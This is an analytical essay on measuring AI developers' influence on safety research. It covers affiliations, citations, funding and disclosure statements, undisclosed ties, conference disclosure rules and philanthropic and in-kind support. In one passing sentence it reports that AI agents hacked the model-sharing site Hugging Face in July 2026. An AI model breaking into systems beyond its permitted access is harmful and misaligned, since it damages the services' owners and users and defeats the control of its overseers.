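One reader objected that **fellowship programmes** could explain why universities seem so central. Programmes such as MATS take mentors from companies and universities, and have contributed to many safety papers (about 185 for MATS). The students replied that fellows may list their graduate school as their affiliation, so a project supervised by a company's researcher could look like university work. The tracker's creators instead credit the fellowship programme, even if the paper mentions it only in the acknowledgements. Their list of programmes includes Anthropic's fellowship. A paper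 from that fellowship could therefore count for a university in one study and a fellowship in the other, without counting for Anthropic in either. The best remedy is to record each fellow's university, programme and mentor's employer separately.

### Citations and the spread of ideas

Citations are a rough measure of how far a company's work reaches beyond its own staff. Strauss and colleagues found that the five companies' papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the six universities' papers. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more total citations than any of the universities.

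These totals depend heavily on a few papers. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters. In a sample from five major AI conferences, Färber and Tampakis found an average of 80 citations for company papers and 24 for university papers, but both groups had a median of 5. In their wider sample, which included journals, removing Google's papers cut the company average from 83.6 to 41.3.

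A citation doesn't always show that an idea persuaded anyone, since critics cite papers too. Researchers also cite a paper when they simply use its model, as with Google's 2018 paper on BERT, an early language model, which had more than 15,000 citations in Färber and Tampakis's data.

Giziński and colleagues tried to follow ideas more directly by searching the abstracts of 166,455 AI papers for **memes**, their term for phrases that spread from paper to paper through citations. A phrase's **meme score** is its frequency multiplied by its **sticking factor** and divided by its **sparking factor**. The sticking factor is the chance that a paper contains the phrase if it cites a paper that does. The sparking factor is the chance that a paper contains the phrase if none of the papers it cites do.

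They illustrate this with six papers, three of which contain a certain phrase, so its frequency is 1/2. Three papers cite a paper with the phrase, and one of those three repeats it, for a sticking factor of 1/3. Of the three that don't cite such a paper, two contain the phrase, for a sparking factor of 2/3. The meme score is 1/2 × 1/3 ÷ 2/3, or 0.25.

To compare companies with universities, the researchers recalculated the sticking factor using only citations to papers from one group. In the example, two papers cite the group's work containing the phrase, and one of them repeats the phrase, so the group's sticking factor is 1/2.

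Giziński and colleagues found no significant difference between universities and large technology companies in how likely their phrases were to be repeated overall. But when they compared the same phrase in both groups, it was more likely to be repeated if the cited paper came from a large technology company. The second test is fairer because it separates the effect of a phrase's source from that of its subject. They nevertheless conclude that talk of "Big Tech domination" is oversimplified, partly because the most-cited papers were joint work with academics.

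Their method can't show where an author found an idea. A paper that cites both Google and Stanford for the same phrase counts for both. The 251 highest-scoring phrases also included ordinary words such as "paper" and "results". For AI safety, a bigger problem is that the data stop in 2020 and the list of large technology companies includes Siemens and Samsung but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Repeating the exercise with recent papers and safety terms such as "scalable oversight" could help test whether researchers pick up such terms more often from AI developers.

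### Whether industry's share is still growing

MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* presents an article that Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published in *Science* in 2023. They found that the share of leading AI conference papers with at least one industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. The share of the largest AI models built by companies rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

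Companies still build nearly all notable AI models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, companies alone produced 87 of the 95 from 2025, companies and universities together produced five, and universities alone produced one. The research group Epoch AI chooses which models count as notable, so these figures leave out other models.

The trend in papers is less clear. At AAAI and IJCAI, Yamauchi and Katsurai found that the share of papers coauthored by companies and academics peaked around 2020 and 2021, then declined until 2023. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that companies and universities published fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind.

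The measured share of papers with a company author also depends on which venues researchers include. In Färber and Tampakis's data, it was about 7% for AI papers in journals and conferences since 2012, but 19% at the five major conferences. The 38% from 2020 is therefore a poor guide to industry's share of AI safety research today.

The tracker's data suggest that the share is much smaller, at least at the main machine-learning conferences. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, 150 (16%) had a link to at least one organisation or funder on the tracker's list. The list includes non-profits and charitable funders as well as AI developers, so the developers' share must be lower than 16%, not counting links the search missed or companies that aren't on the list.

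### Ties that affiliations miss

An affiliation usually records where someone worked when the paper came out, so a researcher who left OpenAI for a university last month will look like any other academic. Such moves are common among the best-connected people in the field. In the network of 200 papers, most authors with several affiliations had changed jobs mid-career. Looking up authors' earlier papers and CVs would reveal many of these past ties. Future jobs may also matter. Almost 70% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2020, so many doctoral students write papers while hoping a company will hire them.

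Consulting work and shareholdings don't appear in an affiliation. Some appear in funding and conflict-of-interest statements, which require a separate search.

**Company review** before publication can also affect papers with no company author. Strauss and colleagues say that academic partnerships with AI companies typically come with tightly restricted access and require the company's approval to publish. A paper written on those terms by five university researchers would count as 0 under every rule in the table. Review can also keep papers by a company's own staff out of the count. The *Financial Times*, for example, has reported that DeepMind is holding back more of its research.

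Academics may also adapt to companies without any formal tie to them. Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024), in *A study of industry influence in the field of AI research*, interviewed 90 academics from AI research networks in the US, the UK and Australia. Some said they had adjusted their research agendas to match industry's interests. They also described pressure from universities and public funders, which reward partnerships with companies. The researchers found participants through direct approaches and personal referrals, so the interviews can't show how common these adjustments and pressures are.

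Affiliations can also exaggerate influence. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then a Microsoft employee, published evidence of racial and gender bias in commercial face recognition systems, including Microsoft's. Full counting would credit that paper to Microsoft.

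## Measuring funding ties, disclosed and undisclosed

A professor whose lab runs on a Google grant looks independent in a count of affiliations. She should disclose the grant in her paper's **funding statement**, usually a few lines in the acknowledgements that name the work's funders. Databases now collect these statements, so researchers can count thousands of company-funded papers. Undisclosed grants are harder to find because researchers need outside records, such as CVs and company announcements.

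### Counting funding statements

Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, counted company funding in 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences, published between 2018 and 2022. They used Scopus, a publication index that extracts funders' names from acknowledgements. Turning those names into a list of companies took four steps:

1. They collected every funder named in the conference papers and in papers one or two citations away from them, because some important AI companies rarely publish at conferences. This gave 78,333 names.
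2. One person looked up the 4,206 names that appeared at least ten times, and marked 382 of them as companies.
3. They merged variants such as "AWS" and "Amazon Research", which left 216 companies.
4. Software compared the remaining names with those 216 and accepted any that were at least 90% similar. This added 2,754 names, for a total of 3,136.

The 3,136 corporate names are therefore mostly different ways of writing the same few hundred. A person checked only 5% of the names, but these made up 74% of all mentions, so mistakes in the automatic step matter less than the number of names it handled suggests. But the software could only find new spellings of companies already on the list, so it would miss a start-up that appeared in fewer than ten papers. This is a serious gap for AI safety research, where a company might fund only a handful of papers.

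The natural measure of industry funding is the share of papers that name a company funder. By this measure, industry's share rose from 0.6% in 1998 to about 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The formula printed in Gnewuch and colleagues' paper instead adds together the shares for five subfields, so if companies funded 10% of the papers in every subfield, the result would be 50%. They can't have used this formula for their results, because the 10% they report for the whole period fits their totals of 4,801 industry-funded papers out of 49,811, or 9.6%.

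Even the correct share is hard to apply to AI developers. The study counts any funder that is neither public nor non-profit, despite the "Big Tech" in its title, so a grant from a carmaker counts as much as one from Google. It also leaves out NeurIPS, which wasn't in the version of Scopus the study used. This omission matters because NeurIPS publishes a lot of safety research and requires authors to disclose their funding. Scopus can record only what authors choose to acknowledge, sometimes with errors, so Gnewuch and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound.

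### Whether funded papers are cited more

Papers with company funding had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers that named no funder. Gnewuch and colleagues also report that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% and 2% for the other two groups. This second comparison is misleading because each group had a different threshold for "highly cited". The percentages match each group's **h-index** (the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. Each group's threshold was therefore its own h-index, which was 570 for industry-funded papers and 893 for those with public or non-profit funding.

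The gap between the medians is real, but funding explains little of the variation in citations between individual papers. Gnewuch and colleagues found a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and wrote that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variance. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 1.8%. Some of the gap may come from papers that introduce popular tools, such as PyTorch, Meta's machine learning library.

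The study's other main claim is that industry-funded research is insular. Gnewuch and colleagues calculated the share of citations that went to industry-funded papers, and found that it was 2 percentage points higher in industry-funded papers than the average across the industry-funded, publicly funded and unfunded groups. But by the same measure, publicly funded and unfunded papers each favoured their own group by more than 2 points. Researchers seem to favour work funded like their own regardless of who funds them, which is unsurprising if researchers with the same type of funding also work on similar problems. The references in industry-funded papers were also newer on average than those in unfunded papers, but only by about three months.

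### Funding and affiliation find different papers

Gnewuch and colleagues found a company funder in 11% of papers from ACL and EMNLP, the two leading conferences on natural language processing (the study of software that handles human language). In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) looked instead for authors affiliated with companies and found them in 32% of ACL papers and 35% of EMNLP papers. The difference in the periods studied can't account for a threefold gap.

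Most gaps in funding statements probably arise because employees rarely list their employer as a funder. A Google researcher thinks of her salary as pay, not a grant, and the first page of her paper already shows where she works. Under NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement*, authors needn't declare an organisation as a competing interest if they have listed it as their primary affiliation. A search of funding statements will therefore miss many papers written inside companies, while a search of affiliations will miss university papers that a company paid for.

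A study needs to search for both company authors and funding acknowledgements, but it can't add the two counts together because some papers may appear in both. If 30 of 100 papers have a company author, 10 thank a company for funding, and 5 do both, then 35 papers have a tie. Depending on the overlap, the total could be from 30 to 40.

*Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* treated a company employee among the authors as company support for the study. Even with this broad definition, only 35% of the 156 papers with ties to Canadian cannabis companies had such support, so counting only support for the study itself would have missed about two-thirds of them. In 82%, an author had declared a personal conflict of interest, most often fees for consulting or advisory board work. But more than half of the 156 papers weren't about cannabis. A medical researcher may list twenty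 companies, only one of which sells cannabis, so anyone counting ties also needs to check whether each tie relates to the paper's subject.

Bosten and Kleinberg searched 58,687 papers from the main archive of natural language processing research for corporate abbreviations, such as "GmbH" and "Corp.", and for brand names. They found that 27.65% had a company author. About nine in ten of those papers also had at least one author from outside industry. Only 18% of workshop papers had a company author, which suggests that companies favour the most prestigious conferences.

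The study counted author affiliations that any reader could see, and it describes every paper with a company author as containing a conflict of interest. This wording makes the study sound as though it found something hidden, but it didn't look for undisclosed funding or check whether authors had declared their interests.

The share of papers at the ten conferences that acknowledged industry funding fell after 2020. Gnewuch and colleagues suggest that companies were moving away from conferences and towards preprints and their own websites. In language research, however, Bosten and Kleinberg found that the share of conference papers with a company author stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, then rose to a peak of 36% in 2022. A drop in acknowledgements is therefore poor evidence that companies are withdrawing, at least in language research.

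### Ties that authors don't disclose

Bak-Coleman and colleagues' 2026 study of social media research is useful for AI because it compares the industry ties a reader can see with those found in public records. The researchers started with 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. For each author, they identified every year in which the author was employed or funded by Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, or wrote a paper with an employee of one of those companies. They used OpenAlex and the companies' public award announcements, and checked every funding and employment tie by hand against another source.

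They then counted a paper as having a **disclosable tie** if any author had a link that fell within the journal's disclosure period, which is three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*. A link to one company counted even if the paper was about another company's platform, on the grounds that research on a competitor's product also affects a company's interests.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of the 295 papers |
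|---|---|
| A company employee among the authors | 8% |
| A declared competing interest | 13% |
| A tie visible anywhere in the paper | 20% |
| Any disclosable tie, visible or not | 49% |

A reader who checked every affiliation, acknowledgement and declaration would therefore miss more than half of the papers with ties. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie. Disclosure didn't clearly improve over time, and authors with ten years of industry support were at most slightly more likely to disclose it than those with one year.

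Authors who don't disclose industry funding aren't necessarily hiding it. In their 2025 paper on industry influence, Bak-Coleman and colleagues attribute most non-disclosure to habit and a lack of awareness. They found several papers whose authors thanked a company for funding and then declared no competing interests, which someone trying to conceal the money would be unlikely to do.

The 49% also depends on the debatable choice to count past collaboration as a tie. Collaboration was the most common kind of tie, ahead of funding, while employment was fairly rare. A sociologist who wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher three years ago, but never received money from Microsoft, counts as tied to industry, and she may reasonably think she has nothing to declare. However, the mix of ties was similar in papers that disclosed them and papers that didn't, so confusion about collaboration can't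 fully explain the missing disclosures.

The choice of what counts as a tie would matter even more for AI safety, because AI developers employ so many of the field's researchers that a large share of academics may have co-authored work with a developer's employee. A study of safety papers should report money, employment and co-authorship separately, so that readers can see how many of the ties involve payment.

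The share of papers with an industry tie also depends on team size, because one author with a tie is enough to mark a whole paper. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a tie. If each author independently had a 21% chance of one, 51% of papers with three authors would have a tie, and 91% of papers with ten. Real ties cluster within teams, so the increase would be less steep, but a field with large teams will still tend to look more dependent on industry than a field with small ones. Comparing AI papers with social media papers would require adjusting for the number of authors.

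Industry support was concentrated among a few people. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years in which each author received funding from a company or collaborated with it, counting each company separately. The average was 1.27 company-years, the highest was 33, and the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything, was 0.919. Much of this inequality arises because most authors had no ties. If the 21% with ties all had the same number of company-years, the Gini coefficient would still be 0.79.

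The people with ties also tended to be prominent. Authors with three or more of the papers were likely to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. Their fame may have attracted the companies, or the companies' money and data may have helped make them famous, but the study doesn't show which. Papers with ties also drew about twice as much attention as the others in citations, news and policy documents.

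### Editors and reviewers

A company's past collaborators can also affect papers they didn't write, because journals recruit prominent researchers as editors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues identified 80 academics who had served as editors for 167 of the 295 papers. Of these editors, 34% had a disclosable tie, compared with 21% of authors, and editors with ties handled 35% of the 167 papers. None of the published papers mentioned the editors' ties.

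The researchers also found that 11% of the papers handled by tied editors were by the editor's own recent co-authors, compared with none of the papers handled by other editors. That 11% is only about six papers, and an editor who has worked with many people will also have more chances to receive a colleague's manuscript.

Peer reviewers are usually anonymous. Only 49 of the papers named any, 82 reviewers in all, and the researchers estimate that 29.9% of these people had a disclosable tie. They used this rate to estimate how many papers had a tie at any stage, including authors, editors and reviewers. Of the 295 papers, 194 had a known tie through an author or editor, which leaves 101. With two reviewers for each paper, the estimate is easy to rework:

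- The chance that neither reviewer has a tie is 0.701 × 0.701, or 49%.
- The chance that at least one does is therefore 51%, which adds about 51 of the 101 papers.
- The total is 245 papers out of 295, or 83%.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues report 79.9%, with a plausible range from 74% to 85%. The simple calculation gives a figure about three points higher, still within that range. It treats the two reviewers as independent, but an editor may choose both from the same circle.

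The bigger uncertainty is whether named reviewers resemble anonymous ones. People who agree to publish their names may be more senior and so have more ties, or they may agree because they have fewer. If 15% of anonymous reviewers had ties, the total would be 75%. If none did, it would still be 66%, so most of the total doesn't depend on assumptions about anonymous reviewers.

The researchers conclude that at most one in five of these papers is likely to be free of industry influence. But they measured ties rather than influence, and some of those ties are slight. In their total, they count a paper whose reviewer once wrote an article with a Google employee the same as a paper whose lead author had a grant from Meta.

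Medical journals don't always ask editors and reviewers about their interests. *Conflict of interest policies for editors and peer reviewers in medical journals* examined 250 journals, of which 71% had a policy for editors and 70% for reviewers.

### How much public data misses

Bak-Coleman and colleagues were able to test their method on the editors because many academics list their grants on a public CV. Published papers and company announcements revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor, with a plausible range from 5% to 25%. Meta accounted for most of the missing years and Google for most of the rest.

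The 49% is the share of papers with at least one tie of any kind, including co-authorship and employment, while the 14% is a share of years of funding, among editors. Because the two figures measure different things, dividing 49% by 14% does not give the true share of papers with ties. The result would be 350%, about seven times the measured share, which is impossible.

Suppose Google funded a professor for seven years and public records show only one of those years, or 14%. If that year falls within the journal's disclosure period, her paper is already counted in the 49%, and finding the other six years wouldn't change the count. The total rises only when the missing funding went to someone on a paper that otherwise looks independent. The researchers think many of the missing ties are redundant in this way, since so much of the support goes to the same people.

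A better check would be to draw a random sample of papers that seem to have no ties, collect every author's CV, and count how many of the papers have a tie after all. If 20 of 100 did, the estimate would rise from 49% to about 59%, because a fifth of the remaining 51% would be reclassified as having ties. Even CVs can omit consulting work, shares and gifts to a laboratory. The social media study would also miss most of these, so its authors describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

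Other researchers will find it hard to check the details because Bak-Coleman and colleagues haven't released their data, which would make the people in it identifiable, or the core of their code, which could be used to recreate the data. A similar study of AI safety would face the same problem, since its data would include a few hundred people who mostly know one another.

### Checking disclosures against outside records

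Researchers who study medicine have a better source in the US government's Open Payments database, which records what drug and device companies pay doctors. The law requires the companies to report these payments, and anyone can compare a doctor's declarations with the companies' reports.

*Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest* (2025) reviews 81 papers on medical research and covers 21 comparisons between authors' disclosures and another record, 12 of which used Open Payments. The share of disclosures that completely matched the other record ranged from 1% among authors in eye medicine to 94% among presenters at surgery conferences. In a study of doctors who had each received at least $1 million from a single maker of orthopaedic devices, only 15% consistently named the company in their papers.

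A high match rate between declarations and payments can hide a low disclosure rate among authors who were paid. In a hypothetical group of 100 authors, 90 received no payments and correctly declared none, while 4 of the 10 who received payments declared them. The match rate is 94%, but the useful figure is the disclosure rate among the paid authors, which is 40%.

A low disclosure rate can also mislead, because most of these comparisons assume that authors should declare every payment from any company, whatever the paper is about. An eye doctor who leaves out a free lunch from the maker of a heart drug is counted as failing to disclose, although few readers would care about that lunch.

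Open Payments doesn't cover what AI developers pay computer scientists. The nearest substitute is a company's own list of the people it supports, which may be incomplete. Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018), in *Coca-Cola*, tested one company's lists. In 2015 the press revealed that Coca-Cola had funded a network of scientists who played down the link between sugary drinks and obesity. The company responded by publishing "transparency lists" for several countries, which together named 218 researchers and experts.

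Serôdio and colleagues searched Web of Science, a publication index, for papers whose funding statements mentioned Coca-Cola. The papers that met the company's own criteria for its lists had 907 authors, only 42 of whom were on those lists.

That overlap makes the lists look less complete than they were. Coca-Cola had promised to name its grant recipients, and most of a paper's authors don't hold the grant. The researchers therefore removed every paper with at least one listed author, which left 152. They emailed the corresponding authors to ask who had received the money. Fourteen confirmed that they had been funded during the relevant years, 29 said they hadn't, and 68 didn't answer. After corrections, 128 papers still acknowledged the company's funding without any of their remaining authors appearing on a list. The 14 confirmations are the strongest evidence of undisclosed funding, because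 those researchers definitely received money and the company hadn't named them.

Serôdio and colleagues also found 38 active academics on Coca-Cola's lists whose indexed papers declared no link to the company. Another listed researcher, an Australian professor, received a $100,000 gift in 2014. He acknowledged Coca-Cola in only 4 of his 61 papers from 2014 to 2016, and the first of the four came out three months after the company made the gift public. The other 57 may not all be failures to disclose, since some may have had nothing to do with the gift.

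Researchers can run the same test for AI. They can search for papers by recipients of a developer's announced grants and fellowships, then find papers that thank the developer and check whether their authors appear on its lists. They should save dated copies of those lists, since Coca-Cola changed its American list at least four times in six months.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues did a rough version of the first step in a 2025 paper. Meta's research blog named more than a thousand people who had received its funding or fellowships, but OpenAlex listed only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged money from Meta. The gap suggests that many recipients don't mention the money, but we can't calculate a rate of non-disclosure from these figures because one counts people and the other counts papers. Some fellows may have published nothing relevant, and others may have written ten papers.

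### Disclosure rules at AI conferences

The main AI conferences ask for very different things:

| Conference | What authors have to disclose |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS | All funding and competing interests from the past 36 months, in the final version of accepted papers |
| ICML | Financial conflicts of interest, such as industry funding, as part of the submission |
| ICLR | Conflicts and sponsorship are suggested topics for an optional ethics statement |
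| ACL | No mandatory conflict of interest statement as of early 2025 |

NeurIPS has the most detailed rule. It covers part-time jobs, sabbaticals, speaking fees, travel, and donated hardware and cloud computing, regardless of the amount. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* puts disclosure at the submission stage, which helps the people who judge the paper but helps readers only if the published version also includes the information. ICLR's rules for 2026 encourage an ethics statement only where authors think their paper raises ethical questions, so researchers who see nothing wrong with their funding have no reason to mention it. For its next conference, ICLR requires authors to explain how they used AI but still only recommends an ethics statement.

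Bosten and Kleinberg find ACL's position odd because researchers must declare their interests when they publish in a journal, but not when they publish at the conferences that matter most in their field. They propose a compulsory statement or checkbox on the submission form.

These differences affect how researchers should read a paper with no disclosure. The cannabis study sorted papers into three groups: those where an author declared a conflict, those where all the authors said they had none, and those with no statement. AI studies should do the same. If a conference doesn't ask for a declaration, the lack of one isn't evidence of independence, and counting it as "no tie" would make authors there appear to have fewer ties than authors at NeurIPS.

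Conferences already hold some of the missing information. ICML requires submitting authors to keep a profile showing at least three years of career history, which the organisers use to avoid assigning papers to reviewers with conflicts of interest. Matching those profiles to accepted papers would reveal many recent jobs at AI developers, but not grants or consulting fees.

Someone also has to check that authors follow disclosure rules. *Public health journals' requirements for authors to disclose funding* finds that, of 173 journals, 94% had a policy on authors' conflicts of interest, but none described a procedure for verifying what authors declared. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that journals audit past papers and share a database of authors' interests. They also want independent researchers to state which specific ties they lack, instead of using the standard phrase that they have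 no competing interests. Their own declaration mentions conference accommodation paid for by Google, and a Meta grant that named one of them but paid him nothing.

### Whether disclosure works

Medical journals have required disclosure for much longer than AI conferences, with mixed results. *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest* includes 27 analyses of how often the required statement was present. The median rate was 33% for journal articles, 71% for meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) and 80% for conference presentations. Rates for articles ranged from 1.4% to 100%, so the median is a poor guide to any particular journal. The review suggests that presentations do better because many slide templates put the disclosure on the second slide, where speakers are unlikely to forget it. AI conferences could easily do something similar by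 adding a compulsory disclosure section to their paper templates.

Disclosure seems to have little effect on expert readers. American obstetricians said in a survey that doctors should be more sceptical of a treatment's benefits when the researchers have a conflict of interest. In a randomised simulation with members of the same professional body, disclosed conflicts made no difference to their judgements. A randomised trial with French general practitioners also found that disclosed conflicts had no effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions. Peer reviewers at an emergency medicine journal said they were worried about conflicts but generally did nothing about them.

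Patients' reactions were less consistent. Some said that a disclosed conflict made them think less of a study, but participants in research on the genetics of addiction trusted the researchers no less after disclosure. Some scholars worry that disclosure can make things worse because a declared payment may seem approved.

The review concludes that disclosure shouldn't be the main way to deal with conflicts of interest, and that researchers have given too little attention to alternatives, such as more public funding. That is a fair reading of the medical evidence, at least for a policy meant to protect readers from biased research. But disclosure statements can also help other researchers compare studies with and without industry support, even if most readers skip them.

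Disclosure statements need to be specific to be useful for measuring funding ties. The review found that studies often combine an author's personal ties with the funding of the study itself, and rarely record the amount of money, how long the relationship lasted or how much control the sponsor had. As a result, nobody can say with much confidence which kinds of tie carry the most risk. AI conferences that are still writing their disclosure rules could ask for these details.

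## Indirect support through philanthropy, donated computing and model access

A researcher can declare every grant she holds without revealing that her money comes from the AI industry. For example, her funding statement may name a foundation but not the foundation's main donor, who owns shares in Anthropic. She may also depend on early access to a model that few people outside the company can use, but she has no funder to declare because the company gave her no money. Anyone counting these **indirect ties** has to find out who funds each supporter and decide how far back to look.

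### Foundations built on technology fortunes

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, supports far more AI safety papers than any other charitable funder. In the AI Safety Research Tracker's data, 120 papers credit it, about 5% of those whose full text was available, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. No AI developer has staff on that many papers. The true number of papers Coefficient Giving supported is probably higher, because the software read only part of each paper's acknowledgements and researchers don't always thank a funder that supports their whole organisation.

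The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched Coefficient Giving in 2011. Their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Facebook's owner, Meta, develops AI, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Bass (2026), a hostile critic writing on X, claims that the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, which was worth $500 million about 16 months earlier and makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. These figures are unconfirmed.

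Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind appear on about 10% of the tracker's safety papers. Counting all 120 papers as tied to a developer would raise industry's measured share to at most 15%, and less if some of the 120 also have authors from these companies. But the tracker's data begin in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, so a careful count would compare the date of each grant with the date of the donor's investment.

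Coefficient Giving's donors are also changing. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50%. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that over $200 million of this came from donors other than her and Moskovitz. Smith describes the organisation as a favourite of Anthropic executives. Berger told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he has no idea how much Anthropic's staff will give, since they are all separate individuals. If more of them give through Coefficient Giving, it will be harder to tell from its name alone where the money for a grant came from.

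This money may soon increase greatly. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith in September that if donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give roughly $40 billion a year, as much as four or five Gates Foundations. Anthropic went public in November. The projection covers every cause, including global health and animal welfare, so most of the money may go to work unrelated to AI. But if 1% of the annual spending went to AI safety research, that would be about $370 million a year, ten times the grant that Coefficient Giving made to Redwood Research in November 2025.

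Redwood is one of the two main groups that OpenAI brought in after AI agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. Berger says that organisations like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This may come true, but Redwood's grant is weak evidence for it, because Coefficient Giving made the grant a year before Anthropic went public.

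A foundation can also steer research without help from a company. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for better tests of what AI models can do, and expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million. If such tests became more common, a study that counted the foundation as an industry funder might conclude that industry support had changed the research agenda, although the foundation chose the topic itself.

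### Company foundations and joint funds

Some charities are too close to a developer to treat as a separate party. Smith expects the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, to be one of the two main channels for the new AI philanthropy, alongside Coefficient Giving. One of the foundation's main areas, "AI resilience", overlaps with what Coefficient Giving funds. A database that sorts funders by legal form would list the foundation's grants as charitable despite its closeness to OpenAI.

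Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, treats an organisation affiliated with an AI developer as a developer itself if substantially the same people govern both. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* gives the OpenAI Foundation as an example. Researchers can apply this rule by comparing the organisations' lists of board members, which are usually public.

Joint funds are harder to classify. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an AI Safety Fund with several philanthropists, starting with a little over $10 million. A paper that acknowledges this fund doesn't name the companies behind it. Full counting would record a tie to all four, while fractional counting would divide the grant in proportion to each donor's contribution. If each company had supplied 15% of such a fund, a $200,000 grant would include $30,000 from each. Who chooses the recipients also matters,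 because a company with no say over the grants can't use them to reward a friendly researcher. Government grant schemes partly funded by companies raise the same problem.

### Gifts to whole university centres

A company can also support a university without paying for any particular paper. It might fund a research centre or a professor's post, and people who work there may never think of themselves as industry-funded. Fossil fuel companies have done this for decades. *Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education* (Hiltner, Eaton and colleagues, 2024) reviews 35 publications on these ties in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia.

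In a clear case of influence through philanthropy, the energy company Enbridge endowed a centre for corporate sustainability at the University of Calgary's business school and could stop paying at any time if it was dissatisfied. Enbridge sought influence over the centre's staff, student awards and board, and its public relations firm managed the centre's image. The university's president sat on Enbridge's board and owned its shares. Few of these facts would appear in a paper's funding statement, and the right to stop payment probably gave Enbridge more power than the size of its gift suggests.

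Board and advisory seats are easier to count than gifts because the names are often public. One group in the review compared the directors and top executives of 238 Canadian fossil fuel companies with the governing boards of 46 universities and 19 research institutes, and found many links. The same search would work for AI developers and the advisory boards of AI centres. It should also cover professors who sit on company boards. For example, the founder of an environmental law programme at Harvard was a director of the oil company ConocoPhillips from 2012 to 2023.

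Universities are much less open about money. Of 104 Harvard departments, institutes and schools that a group of alumni contacted, only 12 disclosed whether they received fossil fuel funding. The share of units with such funding would be 88 percentage points higher if all of the other 92 received it than if none did, so the survey barely narrows down the true share. Energy centres at MIT, Harvard and Stanford also declined to give funding figures to economists who were studying the tone of their reports.

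Freedom of information laws can help at public universities, but they are slow. Emily Eaton, a co-author of the review, spent more than three years asking her own university in Regina, Canada, for the names of its fossil fuel funders, the projects they funded and the amounts. The university refused even after the province's information commissioner recommended disclosure, and released the documents only after losing in court in 2021. Another study in the review instead combined tax forms, foundation reports, news coverage and voluntary disclosures, and found at least $770 million in gifts to American universities from six fossil fuel companies and their allied foundations between 2010 and 2020.

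Campaign groups commissioned about half of the 21 non-academic reports in the review, and students or faculty wrote the rest. Many were part of efforts to remove fossil fuel companies from universities. Such authors look for striking cases, so their reports are good evidence that these arrangements exist but not of how common they are. Hiltner and colleagues themselves say the available data are not enough to measure the full extent of the ties.

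AI has similar arrangements. In 2026 UCLA's engineering school launched a $125 million semiconductor hub with five companies, including Meta (student column in the Daily Bruin, *UCLA’s AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that*, 2026). But a UCLA professor who studies whether chatbots deceive people may get nothing from a centre that works on chips. Treating the whole university as tied to Meta would count her papers as tied to Meta too. By that standard, few papers from any large university would be independent. A study should therefore record whether a gift supported the paper itself, the author's centre or only the university.

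### Computing time, model access and mentors

Charities that refuse a developer's money may still rely on that developer for in-kind support. METR, a non-profit evaluator in California, runs mostly on donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. But it uses what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free access to models that companies normally charge for by the amount of text.

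The value of this support depends on whose costs a researcher uses. For example, a developer might give tokens worth $5 million at list price to an evaluator that has $10 million in cash from other sources. If the researcher counts only cash, the developer supplies 0% of the evaluator's resources. Counting the tokens at list price raises the share to 33%, while counting them at the developer's cost of running the models gives 9% if that cost is only $1 million. List price seems best for measuring dependence because it is roughly what the evaluator would have to pay if the gift ended, but it overstates dependence if the evaluator would buy fewer tokens than it receives free.

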